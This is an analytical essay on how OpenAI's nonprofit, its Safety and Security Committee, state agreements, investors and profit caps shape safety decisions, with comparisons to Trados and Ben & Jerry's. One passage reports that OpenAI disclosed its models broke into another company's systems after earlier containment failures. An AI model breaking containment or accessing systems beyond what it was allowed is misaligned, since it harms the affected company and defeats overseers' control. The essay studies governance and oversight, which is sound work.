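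The states will often hear about a problem too late to prevent it. The nonprofit must give California 21 days' notice before it agrees to a sale of the company, a change to the company's mission or a reduction in its own power to appoint directors. It must also give notice before making any significant change to the SSC's authority. It does not have to give notice before the company releases a model.

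California's attorney general can meet senior people from the company every quarter and members of the nonprofit's strategy committee twice a year. The agreement does not require anyone from the SSC to attend. The state can hire experts at the nonprofit's expense only to review transactions that require 21 days' notice, so it would need other funding for a technical investigation of a disputed release.

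California also has an economic interest in keeping OpenAI. According to the memorandum, the company provides thousands of jobs and contributes more than $1 billion a year to the state's economy. OpenAI also promised in the memorandum to keep its headquarters in California. An attorney general may therefore hesitate before trying to stop the company's main product.

Some of OpenAI's promises are also weaker than they look. The company had to adopt OpenAI's published charter, which includes a promise to help a safety-conscious rival. But Not For Private Gain pointed out that this promise is not in the company's certificate of incorporation, the document that legally binds it. The nonprofit's control depends on a special class of shares, which the nonprofit's board may decide to give up. California would usually get advance notice of such a change, but the agreement does not give the state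 a veto.

### The Safety and Security Committee since 2025

The best public evidence that the committee uses its power is Kolter's May 2026 testimony in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Kolter said the committee had twice "formally requested a delay" of a model, and that its requests for more information had delayed other models. He also said there had been no pushback, according to the transcript that Not For Private Gain quotes.

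Lévesque argues that AI companies resolve every tension between mission and money in favour of money. If either delay was expensive, it would be a counterexample. But outsiders do not know which models the committee delayed, for how long, or what the delays cost. The committee has had its powers since September 2024, so both delays may have happened before OpenAI made its agreements with the states. The managers' lack of pushback might mean that they respect the committee, or that it asked only for short delays they could easily accept.

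The committee's independence is also in doubt, because most of the nonprofit's directors sit on the company's board. In July 2026 OpenAI added David Vélez and Robin Vince to both boards. Not For Private Gain notes that each runs a company that is a significant customer of OpenAI. A customer might want a safe product but also be impatient for a more capable one.

Directors who sit on both boards must serve the mission when they act for the nonprofit. When they act for the company, they must balance several interests on most subjects but consider only the mission on safety and security. Suppose they are deciding how much of the company's computing power to devote to safety research. They must ignore stockholders' returns if this is a safety issue, but the law requires them to consider those returns if it is a budget issue. OpenAI has not said publicly where it draws the line, and Not For Private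 Gain has asked it to publish the contract that defines the SSC's approval right. The group also wants to know whether the SSC reviewed OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon.

Another problem is that the committee's members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit had hired anyone to help them oversee the company. The nonprofit could get more help, because the agreement with California requires the company to give it the staff and resources it reasonably needs, free of charge. If the two disagree about what it needs, the nonprofit's board decides, but nearly the same people would be on both sides.

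At the Musk trial, a lawyer asked Taylor, who chairs both boards, whether the nonprofit had staff dedicated to AI safety research. Taylor answered that the nonprofit was a "grantmaking organization" and that the company was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". The agreements make the SSC, a committee of the nonprofit, responsible for overseeing safety. Taylor's answer is reasonable if he meant only that the company does the research, but a chair who thinks of the nonprofit mainly as a source of grants may not see why it needs safety staff. When OpenAI completed its restructuring, Taylor called the result "the strongest representation of mission-focused governance in the industry today", but his announcement did not mention the SSC.

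In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation, as the nonprofit is now called, appointed the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano to its board and to the SSC. Christiano has worked at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He can observe the company's board but has no vote there. About seven weeks before the states' deadline, his appointment gave the nonprofit a second director who is not also a director of the company. *OpenAI Report Card*, a review written by critics a year after the agreements, calls this the bare minimum because the other nine directors still serve on both boards.

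In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) put the chance of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% in the next year and 15% in the next three. He wrote that AI companies, including OpenAI, were not on track to reduce this risk to an acceptable level, and that outsiders should judge them by "externally verifiable behavior and results". That standard is sensible, but outsiders can hardly apply it to the SSC because they see so little of what it does.

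California's attorney general opened an investigation after OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its models had broken into another company's systems, according to *OpenAI Report Card*. OpenAI has said that its Safety and Security Committee (SSC) will oversee the company's own investigation. Not For Private Gain asks whether anyone had told the committee about earlier failures to contain the models. If nobody had, the committee's power to stop a release would have been of little use, because it would not have known about the danger.

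The mission in the nonprofit's certificate of incorporation binds OpenAI's directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public change to OpenAI's mission since the restructuring. Critics also accuse OpenAI of removing safety from its mission, and Fortune (2026) reported that the mission statement in its tax filings no longer refers to safety. The new wording in the tax filings may reflect OpenAI's priorities, but it does not release the directors from their duty.

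The company also promised to report publicly on its progress towards the mission at least once a year. It does not appear to have published the first report by early December 2026, more than 13 months after the restructuring. Anthropic (2026) has published a Public Benefit Report, which ends with comments from the trust that elects most of its directors. Delaware's statute only required Anthropic to report to its stockholders every two years. Companies are likely to assess themselves generously, but a published report gives an attorney general or a stockholder specific claims to check.

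### *Musk v. Altman*

Musk helped found OpenAI in 2015, left its board in 2018, and sued OpenAI and Altman in 2024. Donors usually have no right to enforce a nonprofit's mission, so he needed another legal basis. He argued that his communications with Altman and Greg Brockman, now OpenAI's president, around the time OpenAI was founded had created a charitable trust, which commits money or property to a charitable purpose. He said they broke that trust when they restructured OpenAI and the nonprofit's board lost sole control of the business.

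Musk also accused Altman and Brockman of unjustly enriching themselves, and accused Microsoft of helping to break the trust. He asked for $150 billion in damages, which would have gone to charity, and asked the court to undo OpenAI's for-profit structure.

The court never decided whether a charitable trust existed or whether anyone had broken it, because it found that Musk had sued too late. *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit* (Goldman, 2026) reports that, after three weeks of testimony, nine jurors took two hours to find that he had missed the three-year time limit. The verdict was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers agreed with it and dismissed the claims in May 2026.

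Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal. The judge suggested that an appeal would be difficult, because the date the time limit expired was a question of fact and a lot of evidence supported the jury's answer. Appeal courts are usually reluctant to overturn such findings.

The time limit for suing is a serious obstacle to enforcing a promise that a company abandons gradually. OpenAI created its for-profit arm in 2019 and kept changing for years afterward. A donor who sued at once might have had little evidence of harm, but one who waited for better evidence could lose the right to sue.

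Even if Musk had won, other plaintiffs would have learned little about safety decisions. He challenged a change in OpenAI's structure, much as New York's attorney general had challenged a hospital's sale, and did not ask the court to review the release of a particular model. But the trial made OpenAI's directors answer questions under oath, and the public learned from Kolter's testimony that the SSC had twice formally requested a delay.

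### Cases that would settle the question

A dispute over a single release would test OpenAI's promises best. Suppose the SSC received a strong warning about a model but, according to its own records, allowed the release because a competitor was about to launch something similar. California could sue, and OpenAI might reply that the committee had considered only the mission, because humanity is safer when a careful company stays ahead. The judge would have to decide whether this was the committee's real reason or an excuse for protecting revenue.

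If California won, directors would know that they could not justify every profitable release by mentioning the mission. If the judge instead held that courts must accept any sincere explanation, the public's protection under the rule would depend on the committee members. The attorney general would still have some influence, since a company may change its plans to avoid an investigation or an embarrassing trial.

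Most other public benefit corporations have no rule that puts the mission first on safety, so a stockholder would have to bring a different kind of case, showing that the directors had released a product without seriously considering the people it might injure. The court would then have to decide how much consideration the balancing duty requires, which Cook did not need to do in the MPower case. If the stockholder lost even on those facts, the balancing duty would seem to allow directors to be careful without requiring it.

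OpenAI could answer some of these questions without a lawsuit by publishing the September 2024 document that defines the SSC's powers and disclosing how long the two delays lasted and roughly what they cost. A delay that cost billions of dollars would be strong evidence against the view that money always determines these decisions. If the committee only held a model back for a few days while engineers finished a test, that would be consistent with every side's view.

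## How investor board seats and profit shares change a board's choices

Investors in young companies seldom rely on fiduciary duties alone to protect their money. In 2000 the venture arm of the bank Wachovia invested $5 million in Trados, a translation software company. Laster (2013), in *In re Trados Incorporated Shareholder Litigation*, lists the rights that came with the shares. Wachovia could name a director. Trados needed the consent of the holders of Wachovia's class of shares to issue stock, pay dividends, change the size of the board or sell control of the company. If someone bought Trados, Wachovia would get back its money plus 8% a year before the founders and employees received anything.

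Lawyers call shares with such rights preferred stock, and the sum their holders collect first is the liquidation preference. Founders and employees usually own common stock, which receives whatever is left. None of Wachovia's rights concerned safety, but rights like these can affect how long a board is willing to delay a product, and so can the way investors share in the profits.

### Seats, vetoes and the next round of money

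Venture capital funds raise money from institutions such as pension funds and invest it in start-ups. *Risk-Seeking Governance* (Broughman and Wansley, 2023) reports that the fund leading an investment round usually gets to appoint a director. That director sees the accounts, questions the managers, and votes on large contracts and changes to the business plan. One director's vote rarely decides the outcome, but investors had chosen five of Trados's seven directors by the time the company was sold.

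Smaller investors may get an observer seat instead. An observer attends board meetings but cannot vote, and generally owes the company no fiduciary duties. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* notes that Microsoft had an observer at OpenAI until 2024, when it gave up the seat because of antitrust concerns. An observer who hears the board discuss a delay can alert the investor before the board decides.

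A veto lets an investor block a decision but not make one, so Wachovia could not have used its vetoes to order the release of a product. But an investor with the same rights could refuse to let a company issue shares to fund another year of testing, or could agree only in return for an earlier launch.

Staged funding puts more direct pressure on the timetable. Venture funds usually provide enough money for 12 to 24 months and agree on targets the company must reach before the next round. Suppose a company has enough cash for 14 months and plans to launch its product in month 10. Six more months of testing would move the launch to month 16, two months after the money runs out. The board would have to ask its investors for more money, and they could refuse.

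An existing investor's refusal to put in more money also discourages other investors, who assume that existing investors know the company best. In late 2004 the funds that had invested in Trados declined to put in more, and the chief executive had to borrow. Laster accepted that no outside fund would have invested unless the existing funds did too.

Investors who control the board can also replace the chief executive. In April 2004 Trados's board dismissed its chief executive, who had repeatedly missed his budgets. It made one of the founders, Jochen Hummel, acting president, but told him to consult two of the investor directors before doing anything important.

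Investors often gain this power only as a company matures. In *Board Dynamics over the Startup Life Cycle*, Ewens and Malenko (2025) studied how the boards of venture-funded companies change and found that founders typically have control at the start. Independent directors join the typical board after the second round of funding and hold the deciding vote. They are especially common where founders and investors are more likely to clash. Investors take control later, and the independent directors then act more as advisers than as mediators.

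Founders have been keeping control for longer. Broughman and Wansley cite figures showing that in 2002 investors controlled 37.3% of boards after the first major funding round, but only 10.1% in 2017. A study from the mid-1990s found that 40% of founders serving as chief executive lost the job within 40 months. Among companies that first raised venture money between 2004 and 2014, about 15% had replaced the founder within four years. Investors' votes therefore have less effect on what young companies do than they once did, although founders still need the next round of money.

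### Serving a company and a fund

An investor director owes the same duties as every other director, to the company and all its stockholders. A director who is also a partner in a venture fund owes duties to the fund's investors as well. These duties can conflict when the two groups' interests diverge. Delaware law does not relax the director's duty to the company in that case, even if everyone knew about the fund role when the director joined the board.

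The interests of Trados's stockholders diverged in 2005. The company was growing and had just made a record quarterly profit of $1.1 million, but it had no prospect of the very high returns its investors wanted. Sameer Gandhi, a partner at the venture firm Sequoia, had decided more than two years earlier to spend little time on Trados beyond its board meetings. He testified that he would rather work on something new that might become the next Google.

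The board sold Trados to a competitor, SDL, for $60 million. The preferred stockholders' liquidation preference was $57.9 million, which would have left $2.1 million for the common stockholders. But the board had adopted a plan that rewarded managers for selling the company, and they received the first $7.8 million. The preferred stockholders received the remaining $52.2 million, and the common stockholders received nothing.

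A common stockholder sued, arguing that the directors should have kept the company going. Laster found that six of the seven directors had conflicts of interest. Three were partners in funds that would collect the preference. A fourth had close business ties to Sequoia and owned preferred stock. The other two were managers who gained from the bonus plan. Hummel's share of the plan rose from 12% to 14% after he complained about its terms, and two days later the finance director described him as "obviously a lock" to vote for the sale.

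Because most of the board had a conflict of interest, the business judgment rule did not protect the decision. The directors had to prove that the sale was entirely fair, a test that covers both how they reached the deal and what the stockholders got. Laster found no sign that the directors had tried to treat the common stockholders fairly when they reached the deal, and he described some of their testimony as a "litigation construct".

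The defendants won because of the price. Their expert estimated that Trados would be worth $51.9 million if it stayed independent and its optimistic business plan succeeded. That was less than the preferred stockholders were owed, and the amount owed was growing by 8% a year. Laster concluded that the common stock had been worth nothing before the sale, so its owners had lost nothing.

The ruling means that investor directors cannot defend a decision by saying it was good for their fund. It would seldom help someone who objects to an unsafe product, though. When Trados was sold, some stockholders received money and others did not. If a hasty release makes every share more valuable, the fund and the other stockholders all gain, and the people at risk may own no shares. Broughman and Wansley think the sale or stock market listing of a start-up is the one kind of board decision that can be worth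 suing over. The costs and benefits of other strategies are usually too uncertain for a plaintiff to prove that a conflict changed the outcome.

### Delaware's new rules on conflicts

In March 2025 Delaware passed Senate Bill 21, which limited stockholders' access to company records and rewrote section 144 of the state's company law. Section 144 covers transactions in which directors or controlling stockholders have a personal interest.

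If some directors have a conflict, the deal is now protected when a majority of the directors without one approve it in good faith, knowing the important facts and without gross negligence. If most of the board has a conflict, that approval must come from a committee of at least two disinterested directors. An informed vote by the disinterested stockholders also protects the deal, and without either approval, a deal can still survive if it is fair. Trados had only one director whose independence nobody disputed, so to be protected under these rules it would have needed to find another or hold a stockholder vote.

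The law, like the MPower ruling, does not treat a director's appointment by an interested investor as a conflict in itself. This helps independent experts whom an investor puts on the board, but it would not have helped the three partners at Trados, because their own funds were receiving the money.

Delaware also made its rules for controlling stockholders easier to satisfy. Its courts had required approval from both an independent committee and the other stockholders before they would apply the business judgment rule to a controller's deal. Either approval is now enough, unless the controller is taking a listed company private. The law also now defines a controlling stockholder more narrowly, as one that holds a majority of the votes, has the right to choose most of the directors, or holds at least a third of the votes and has enough power over management to act like a majority owner. Under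 this definition, OpenAI's nonprofit is a controlling stockholder with about 26% of the shares because it appoints the board, while Microsoft's 27% is not enough by itself.

Senate Bill 21 probably matters more for contracts than for decisions about releasing products. If a cloud company with a seat on an AI company's board wanted to sell that company computing power, the new rules would make the contract easier to defend, even if its terms rewarded rapid growth. A vote on whether a model is safe enough to release usually involves no such deal, and stockholders still have few ways to challenge that vote, as they did before 2025.

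### Why venture funds accept long odds

Most of a venture fund's profit comes from one or two companies. In data that Broughman and Wansley cite from a large investor in many funds, about 6% of the investments produced about 60% of the returns. The most successful funds also had more investments that lost money. If a fund makes 20 equal investments and 19 become worthless, it still triples its money if the other one returns 60 times what it cost.

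The fund's managers have another reason to favor risk. They usually receive an annual fee and 20% of the profits, but do not share the losses. Suppose a $100 million fund could follow a cautious strategy certain to return $120 million. The managers' share of the profit would be $4 million. A riskier strategy has an even chance of returning $200 million or nothing. The managers' share would be $20 million if it succeeded, or $10 million on average, even though the strategy's average return would be only the $100 million invested.

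Founders have more to fear from failure than funds do, because most of their wealth is often in one company. Broughman and Wansley argue that funds overcome founders' reluctance to take risks through an unspoken bargain. Founders pursue rapid growth, and in return the fund avoids replacing them, lets them sell some shares early, and helps them find another job if the company fails. This would explain why investors who want risk have been giving founders more control, since an investor does not need a board majority if the founder has already agreed to take the risk.

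Some of the strategies they describe for growing quickly could clearly endanger other people, such as selling unfinished products, neglecting compliance, or breaking a law in the hope that the company's popularity will force legislators to change the law. The founder and the fund have each accepted the risk in return for something, but customers and the public have not.

Broughman and Wansley support this theory with a mathematical model, broad trends and examples such as Uber and the office rental company WeWork. They do not measure whether venture funding leads to more accidents. They also accept that competition between funds for the best founders may explain part of the shift in control. When a founder who controls the board behaves recklessly, it is hard to know whether the investors encouraged it or failed to stop it.

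Preferred stock can make investors more cautious than the founders. Laster quotes an example by Broughman and another law professor, Jesse Fried. A start-up has an even chance of being worth $90 million or nothing in a year, and its investors have a liquidation preference of $50 million. A buyer offers $45 million today. The investors would take all of it, which is more than the $25 million they could expect on average if the company carried on. The common stockholders would get nothing from the sale but could expect $20 million on average if the company carried on.

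A fund may want a company to take big risks when it is young, and to sell quickly if it has done only moderately well. A quick sale reduces the fund's financial risk but doesn't necessarily protect the public, because the buyer may be less careful than the company it buys.

### How a profit cap changes the sums

A profit cap is meant to make gambles less attractive to investors. Suppose a safe plan would make a company worth 100, in any currency. A risky plan has a 30% chance of making it worth 400 and otherwise leaves it worth nothing, so the company would be worth 120 on average. An investor with 10% of the shares would receive 10 from the safe plan and an average of 12 from the risky one. An investor who cares only about the average would choose the risky plan.

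Now suppose the investor can never receive more than 15. The safe plan still pays 10. The risky plan pays 15 instead of 40 if it succeeds, so its average value to the investor falls to 4.5, and the safe plan becomes much more attractive. In general, the risky plan is worth

*chance of success × the smaller of (the cap, the investor's share of the company if it succeeds).*

| Cap on the investor's payout | Safe plan | Risky plan, on average | Investor prefers |
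|---|---|---|---|
| None, or 40 and above | 10 | 12 | Risky |
| 35 | 10 | 10.5 | Risky |
| 15 | 10 | 4.5 | Safe |

A cap above 40 has no effect, because the investor would never reach it. A cap of 35 reduces the reward for success, but the cap has to be below about 33 to change the investor's mind. A cap that looks strict when the investor signs the contract may therefore not change any decision the board faces.

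With a cap of 15, success also leaves 25 above the cap for someone else, which is worth 7.5 on average. If that money goes to a nonprofit, the nonprofit has a financial reason to prefer the risky plan. The cap makes the board safer only if the people who control the board do not judge their success by how much money the nonprofit receives.

A cap also does little about dangers that leave the company's finances mostly intact. Suppose another plan would make the company worth 110 instead of 100, but with a 1% chance of a disaster that kills members of the public and leaves the company worthless. The investor's expected payout would be 10.89, which reflects the possible loss of the company but not the deaths. The investor would prefer this plan to the safe plan's 10, with or without a cap of 15. Only a cap very close to 10 would change that preference.

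### OpenAI's cap and its removal

OpenAI's 2019 profit cap applied to Microsoft, which initially invested $1 billion and had invested more than $13 billion by 2024. Ebrahim writes that Microsoft was promised a share of future profits up to 100 times its initial investment, but no seat on the nonprofit's board. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* applies the same multiple to the whole $13 billion and calculates a limit of $1.3 trillion. OpenAI would have had to become one of the largest companies in the world before the cap reduced Microsoft's profits.

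When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, Microsoft's 27% stake was worth about $135 billion, roughly ten times what it had invested. With returns that far below the limit, a cap of 100 times the investment would have done almost nothing to make Microsoft more cautious about the decisions OpenAI faced that year. The cap would have mattered if OpenAI had become worth many trillions of dollars. An investor who had already reached it would have gained nothing more if the company won a race with competitors, and might have wanted the company to slow down and protect what it had.

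Investors were able to get rid of the profit cap without a vote on the board. In late 2024, a group of them provided $6.6 billion that would become debt unless OpenAI became a more conventional company, with shares and no limit on profits. Debt has to be repaid whether or not a company is profitable, and OpenAI was spending heavily. The directors could still legally keep the old structure, but OpenAI would then owe these investors several billion dollars.

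OpenAI removed the cap when it restructured, and two months later the Japanese conglomerate SoftBank completed a $41 billion investment. The nonprofit still appoints the company's directors, who must put the mission first when making safety decisions, so investors did not get everything they might have wanted. This is strong evidence that funding terms can change a company's structure, but it does not show that they changed a decision about a particular model.

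Not For Private Gain criticises the removal of the profit cap because the cap limited investors' influence in futures where OpenAI becomes extremely powerful. In exchange for the cap, the nonprofit received shares that were worth close to $200 billion by September 2026, which it can use to fund its charitable work. But it gave up its largest possible gains, because all returns above the cap would have gone to it under the old arrangement. Investors now have a reason to want more growth however large the company becomes.

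### Executives with stock options

Companies can also make their own managers more willing to take risks by granting them stock options, which let an executive buy shares later at a price set today. If the shares rise, the executive keeps the difference, but if they fall, the executive can leave the option unused and lose nothing.

In the earlier example, suppose the company is worth 100 today and the chief executive has an option to buy 1% of it for 1. The option is worth nothing under the safe plan. Under the risky plan, it pays 3 if the company becomes worth 400, for an average of 0.9. If the chance of success were only 20%, the risky plan would be worth less to stockholders than the safe one, but the chief executive would still gain from choosing it.

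Wowak, Mannor and Wowak (2015), in *Throwing Caution to the Wind*, looked for this effect in product recalls at American companies regulated by the Food and Drug Administration. Companies whose chief executives received more of their pay in stock options had more recalls. The link was weaker when the chief executive was a founder or had been in the job longer, perhaps because these executives care more about the company's reputation or feel secure enough to be careful.

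Recalls are a much better measure of safety than share prices, but the study compares companies that chose their own pay schemes. A board that wants rapid growth might grant more options and also spend less on quality control, in which case the options would not have caused the recalls. A recall can also mean that a company was quick to find and report a fault. The result still fits the arithmetic above, and start-ups that pay staff partly in shares give them the same kind of incentive.

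### Investors who keep watch

The older view of venture funds, which Broughman and Wansley call the monitor model, treats investors as a check on founders. A founder may know about problems that outsiders cannot see, and may waste money or hide bad news. A director from a fund can ask for the company's figures, compare them with other companies' figures, and threaten to withhold the next round of funding. Broughman and Wansley cite research finding that companies do better when investors replace founders, and an older survey in which venture capitalists said they spent about half their time monitoring companies.

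Some of the worst scandals occurred at companies that investors did not watch closely. Sequoia and the other venture funds that backed FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange, did not take board seats and did not know the company was stealing billions of dollars from its customers. A director with access to the accounts might have discovered the theft. The investors also lost money, so they would have had good reason to stop it if they had known.

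Investors who hold board seats do not always act on misconduct. At Uber, investor directors tolerated the company spying on regulators and ignoring credible complaints of sexual harassment. The founder, Travis Kalanick, resigned as chief executive in June 2017 under pressure from investors. Two months later the venture firm Benchmark, whose stake was worth several billion dollars, sued to remove him from the board. Other founders said publicly that they would hesitate to take Benchmark's money. A fund that depends on attracting promising founders may stay quiet about misconduct until the damage to its existing investment is very large.

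Investors could also use their contracts to demand caution. A fund could make passing an independent safety test one of the targets for the next funding round, or require the board to approve any release that failed one. Adding such a term would cost little compared with the investment. Funds have an obvious reason to ask for it when an accident would ruin the company, but less reason when the harm would fall on third parties and the company could survive.

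The two accounts can therefore both be right about different risks. Fraud, sloppy accounting and defects that drive customers away cost investors money, so a watchful investor director should reduce them. But a venture fund has the most reason to encourage a lawful gamble that could make the company enormously valuable while putting the public at risk. At the same company, an investor might insist on honest reports of test results and then vote for release.

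### Evidence that could separate the two effects

Simply comparing companies with and without investor directors would not reveal much, because funds choose companies that are already growing quickly, and fast-growing companies may have more accidents whoever sits on the board. Researchers would need cases in which investors gained or lost power for reasons unrelated to the company's safety. For example, competition law might force a fund to give up a seat, or a director might leave because the fund was closing. Private equity buyouts offer a related test, because control changes on a known date.

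A study would have to measure harm separately for investors, customers and outsiders. If investor directors mainly monitor management, fraud and costly recalls should fall after they join a board, and injuries to the public should not rise. If they mainly encourage risk-taking, companies should shorten their tests and have serious accidents more often, especially when an investor stands to make a very large gain. If fraud fell while harm to outsiders rose, that would mean investor directors do both.

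Researchers could learn more from board records than from accident figures, because serious accidents are rare. The most useful records would cover decisions where directors disagreed about whether to delay a product. Researchers could check whether investor directors voted differently from independent directors who had read the same report, and whether investor directors' votes changed when a funding deadline was close or their profits were capped. Few private companies publish such records, so for now the clearest cases are disagreements between boards and their investors that became public.

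## What happened when boards overrode their investors

Investors can usually replace a board that defies them. Fried and Reiter use the term "mission guardians" for people whom investors did not choose and who may put a company's mission ahead of profit. They know of only three companies that took investors' money and had mission guardians, where mission and profit were likely to clash: Ben & Jerry's, OpenAI and Anthropic.

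Fried and Reiter think guardians may do too much as well as too little. Critics usually expect them to do too little, because the company needs money and staff and will drift towards profit. But while a company can tie a manager's pay to profit, it has no comparable way to reward someone for benefiting humanity. If investors also cannot dismiss the guardians, nothing corrects a guardian who misreads the mission or overestimates their own power. The mission may require guardians to hurt investors, so doing that is not in itself a failure. In the worst case, which Fried and Reiter call "double trouble", guardians hurt investors and set back the mission too. Fried discloses that he was an expert witness in a confidential arbitration connected to one of the disputes.

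Guardians can set back their own cause because a board that tries to stop something may lose. In the earlier example of the $400 billion company, the delay cost $12 billion and spared the public $25 billion of expected harm, a net gain of $13 billion. Suppose investors and staff might force the board to back down, and a more compliant board would then cut corners. If that raised the chance of the $5 trillion accident by 0.1 percentage points, it would add $5 billion of expected harm. The board should insist on the delay only if

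*chance the decision holds × $13 billion > chance it fails × $5 billion.*

With these invented figures, the decision to delay needs at least a 28% chance of holding. A director who considers whether a delay is right but not whether it will last could leave the public worse off.

### Ben & Jerry's and the Israeli licence

Ben Cohen and Jerry Greenfield founded the ice cream company Ben & Jerry's in Vermont in 1978 and mixed business with progressive politics. By 1999 Ben & Jerry's shares had lost nearly half their peak value, and in 2000 the consumer goods group Unilever bought the company. To secure the deal, Unilever accepted an unusual board on which it filled only two of the 11 seats and the other nine directors chose their own successors.

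Unilever appointed the chief executive and controlled finances and operations. The independent directors had "primary responsibility" for the company's social mission and brand integrity. They could block any use of the trademark that they reasonably judged inconsistent with that integrity.

For two decades the directors and Unilever kept their disputes private, and the directors sometimes won. In 2008 the chief executive proposed closing a factory in Waterbury, Vermont. According to the directors, they objected that this would devastate the local economy, and Unilever kept the factory open.

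The public fight was over sales in territories beyond Israel's 1967 borders. Avi Zinger had made and sold Ben & Jerry's in Israel under licence since the late 1980s, and he also sold it in those territories. The board wanted to end sales there, but Israeli law did not let Zinger refuse customers in the territories while selling in Israel. On 19 July 2021, over Unilever's objections, Ben & Jerry's announced that it would not renew his licence at the end of 2022. The chief executive also promised to stay in Israel "through a different arrangement", but the board told NBC News that it had not agreed to this.

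Several Republican senators urged Unilever to reverse the decision, and at least six American states ordered their pension funds to sell Unilever securities. Unilever's market value quickly fell by almost $10 billion. Nelson Peltz, an investor known for demanding changes at companies, advised Unilever's chief executive to end the boycott and later joined the company's board.

In June 2022 Unilever settled Zinger's lawsuit by giving him the Israeli business and the rights to the Hebrew and Arabic versions of the brand. His licence had been about to expire, but now he could sell the ice cream in Israel and the territories indefinitely, which was the opposite of what the directors wanted.

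The directors sued, and Unilever settled that December. It agreed to buy almonds from Palestinian farmers and to give $5 million to human rights groups, which the board's chair, Anuradha Mittal, would choose in consultation with Unilever. The two sides soon disagreed over Mittal's choices, and an arbitrator found that Unilever had reasonably rejected the first two groups.

In 2025 Unilever moved its ice cream brands into a separate company, Magnum. Magnum imposed a term limit that removed Mittal and two other directors. The remaining independent directors resigned rather than sign Magnum's code of conduct. In early 2026 the former directors asked a court to let them challenge the changes.

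### Too much power or too little?

Fried and Reiter blame the guardians. They point out that the 2000 agreement tied the board to the company's "historical social mission", which had covered causes such as sustainable farming and charity, and that the mission was nonpartisan under the company's founding document. The directors had stretched a fairly specific mission to cover one of the world's most bitter disputes. OpenAI's and Anthropic's missions are much broader, so their guardians have even more room to interpret them.

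*Social Mission Impossible* (2024), a law review article, instead blames the parent company, arguing that this kind of structure exposes a company with a social purpose to "an unchecked parent corporation" that has other motives. Fortune (2026) reports that Ben & Jerry's has also accused Unilever of dismissing the ice cream company's chief executive, David Stever, for supporting its activism.

Both accounts fit the outcome. The directors were bold enough to start a fight that hurt Unilever, their company's owner, but they could not stop it from giving away the Israeli business. If they had controlled the company's assets, they might have achieved their aim, but Unilever's investors would still have borne the cost.

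The dispute's cost to those investors is hard to estimate, because Unilever published disappointing results at about the same time as the announcement and rising commodity prices were hurting its profit margins. Its shares would probably have fallen anyway. New York's pension fund sold a holding of $111 million, less than a tenth of 1% of a company worth about $150 billion. Unilever's chief executive announced his retirement in September 2022, but by then he had also failed to buy part of the drug company GSK. The dispute clearly cost Unilever money and took up a great deal of management time, but it is unlikely to account for the whole $10 billion.

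### OpenAI dismisses its chief executive

OpenAI's nonprofit board had far more power than the independent directors at Ben & Jerry's. It controlled the for-profit arm and could dismiss the chief executive, and its duty was to the mission. In November 2023 the board had six members. Altman was chief executive, Brockman chaired the board, and Ilya Sutskever was chief scientist. The other three, Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo, did not work at OpenAI.

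On 17 November the board removed Altman as chief executive and as a director. It said publicly that he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board". Microsoft learned of the decision only minutes before the announcement. Brockman resigned in protest.

Investors and senior managers pressed for Altman's return. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told the directors that their duty could not be to let the company die. One replied that "the destruction of the company could be consistent with the board's mission". The director had a legal point, because a nonprofit devoted to safe AI does not exist to keep its subsidiary in business, but the reply was a poor way to win over people whose jobs and savings depended on the company.

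On 19 November the board appointed Emmett Shear, a former head of the streaming site Twitch, as interim chief executive. Microsoft then announced that it would hire Altman, Brockman and colleagues who wanted to join them. The next day about 700 of OpenAI's 770 employees signed a letter saying they would leave for Microsoft unless the directors resigned and Altman returned. Sutskever signed it too and said publicly that he regretted his part in the dismissal.

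The board gave in on 22 November. Altman returned as chief executive, every remaining director except D'Angelo agreed to leave, and Microsoft gained the right to send an observer to board meetings. Altman rejoined the board the following March.

Microsoft's offer made the employees' threat to resign believable because they could move together to a rich company that already supplied their computing power, instead of having to look for work. Many also owned OpenAI shares, which would have lost most of their value if the company had collapsed.

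### Was the dismissal about safety?

People disagree about why the directors had lost confidence in Altman, but nobody seriously disputes that the board had the power to dismiss him, that it accused him of a lack of candour, or that staff and investors made it back down.

Press reports cited by Fried and Reiter suggest that safety played a part in the board's decision to fire Altman. Some directors reportedly thought he was bringing products to market too quickly, and the board learned of ChatGPT's release only afterwards. Altman had also clashed with Toner over a paper in which she criticised OpenAI's approach to safety and praised Anthropic's. But according to Stokel-Walker's *As Anthropic Goes Public* (2026), a later independent review found that the cause was a breakdown in trust rather than concerns about AI safety.

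The two explanations overlap. Part-time directors depend on the chief executive to tell them about dangers, so if they can't trust what he says, they can't oversee safety properly, even if they have no complaint about a particular product. But in its statement the board named no model it wanted to stop and no test it wanted to run, so the dismissal is a poor example of a board choosing between safety and profit.

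After a trial in 2026, the court dismissed the claims in Musk's lawsuit as too late and made no finding about why the board had removed Altman. Kolter testified about the Safety and Security Committee, which gained its powers after Altman returned.

Fried and Reiter accept that the directors may simply have disliked Altman, but they argue that double trouble followed regardless of the motive. The motive matters more than they allow, because if the directors acted because they thought Altman was misleading them, they did what any board may do with a chief executive it distrusts, and we can learn little from the case about guardians who sacrifice profit for a mission.

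The damage is also open to question. Investors came close to disaster, but OpenAI recovered quickly, and the employee share sale that valued it at $80 billion came only three months later.

The harm to safety is more plausible. Most of the directors who had confronted Altman left. Sutskever and Mira Murati, OpenAI's chief technology officer, also left, and both started competing companies. Fried and Reiter count Sutskever and Murati among OpenAI's most safety-minded researchers, but the two had signed the letter demanding Altman's return and might have left anyway.

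The case is strong evidence for the view that money and staff determine the outcome, at least when a board tries to remove a popular chief executive. The directors asked employees to accept the loss but offered only a short statement about candour, which gave people who cared about safety little reason to side with the board. A board that explained a specific danger might have kept more of its staff.

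### Foundations that agree with their investors

Foundations and trusts control some successful companies without fights like these. The Hershey Trust, which supports a school, has about 80% of the votes in the chocolate maker Hershey and in effect chooses the company's whole board. The Novo Nordisk Foundation appoints most of the directors of the Danish drug company Novo Nordisk.

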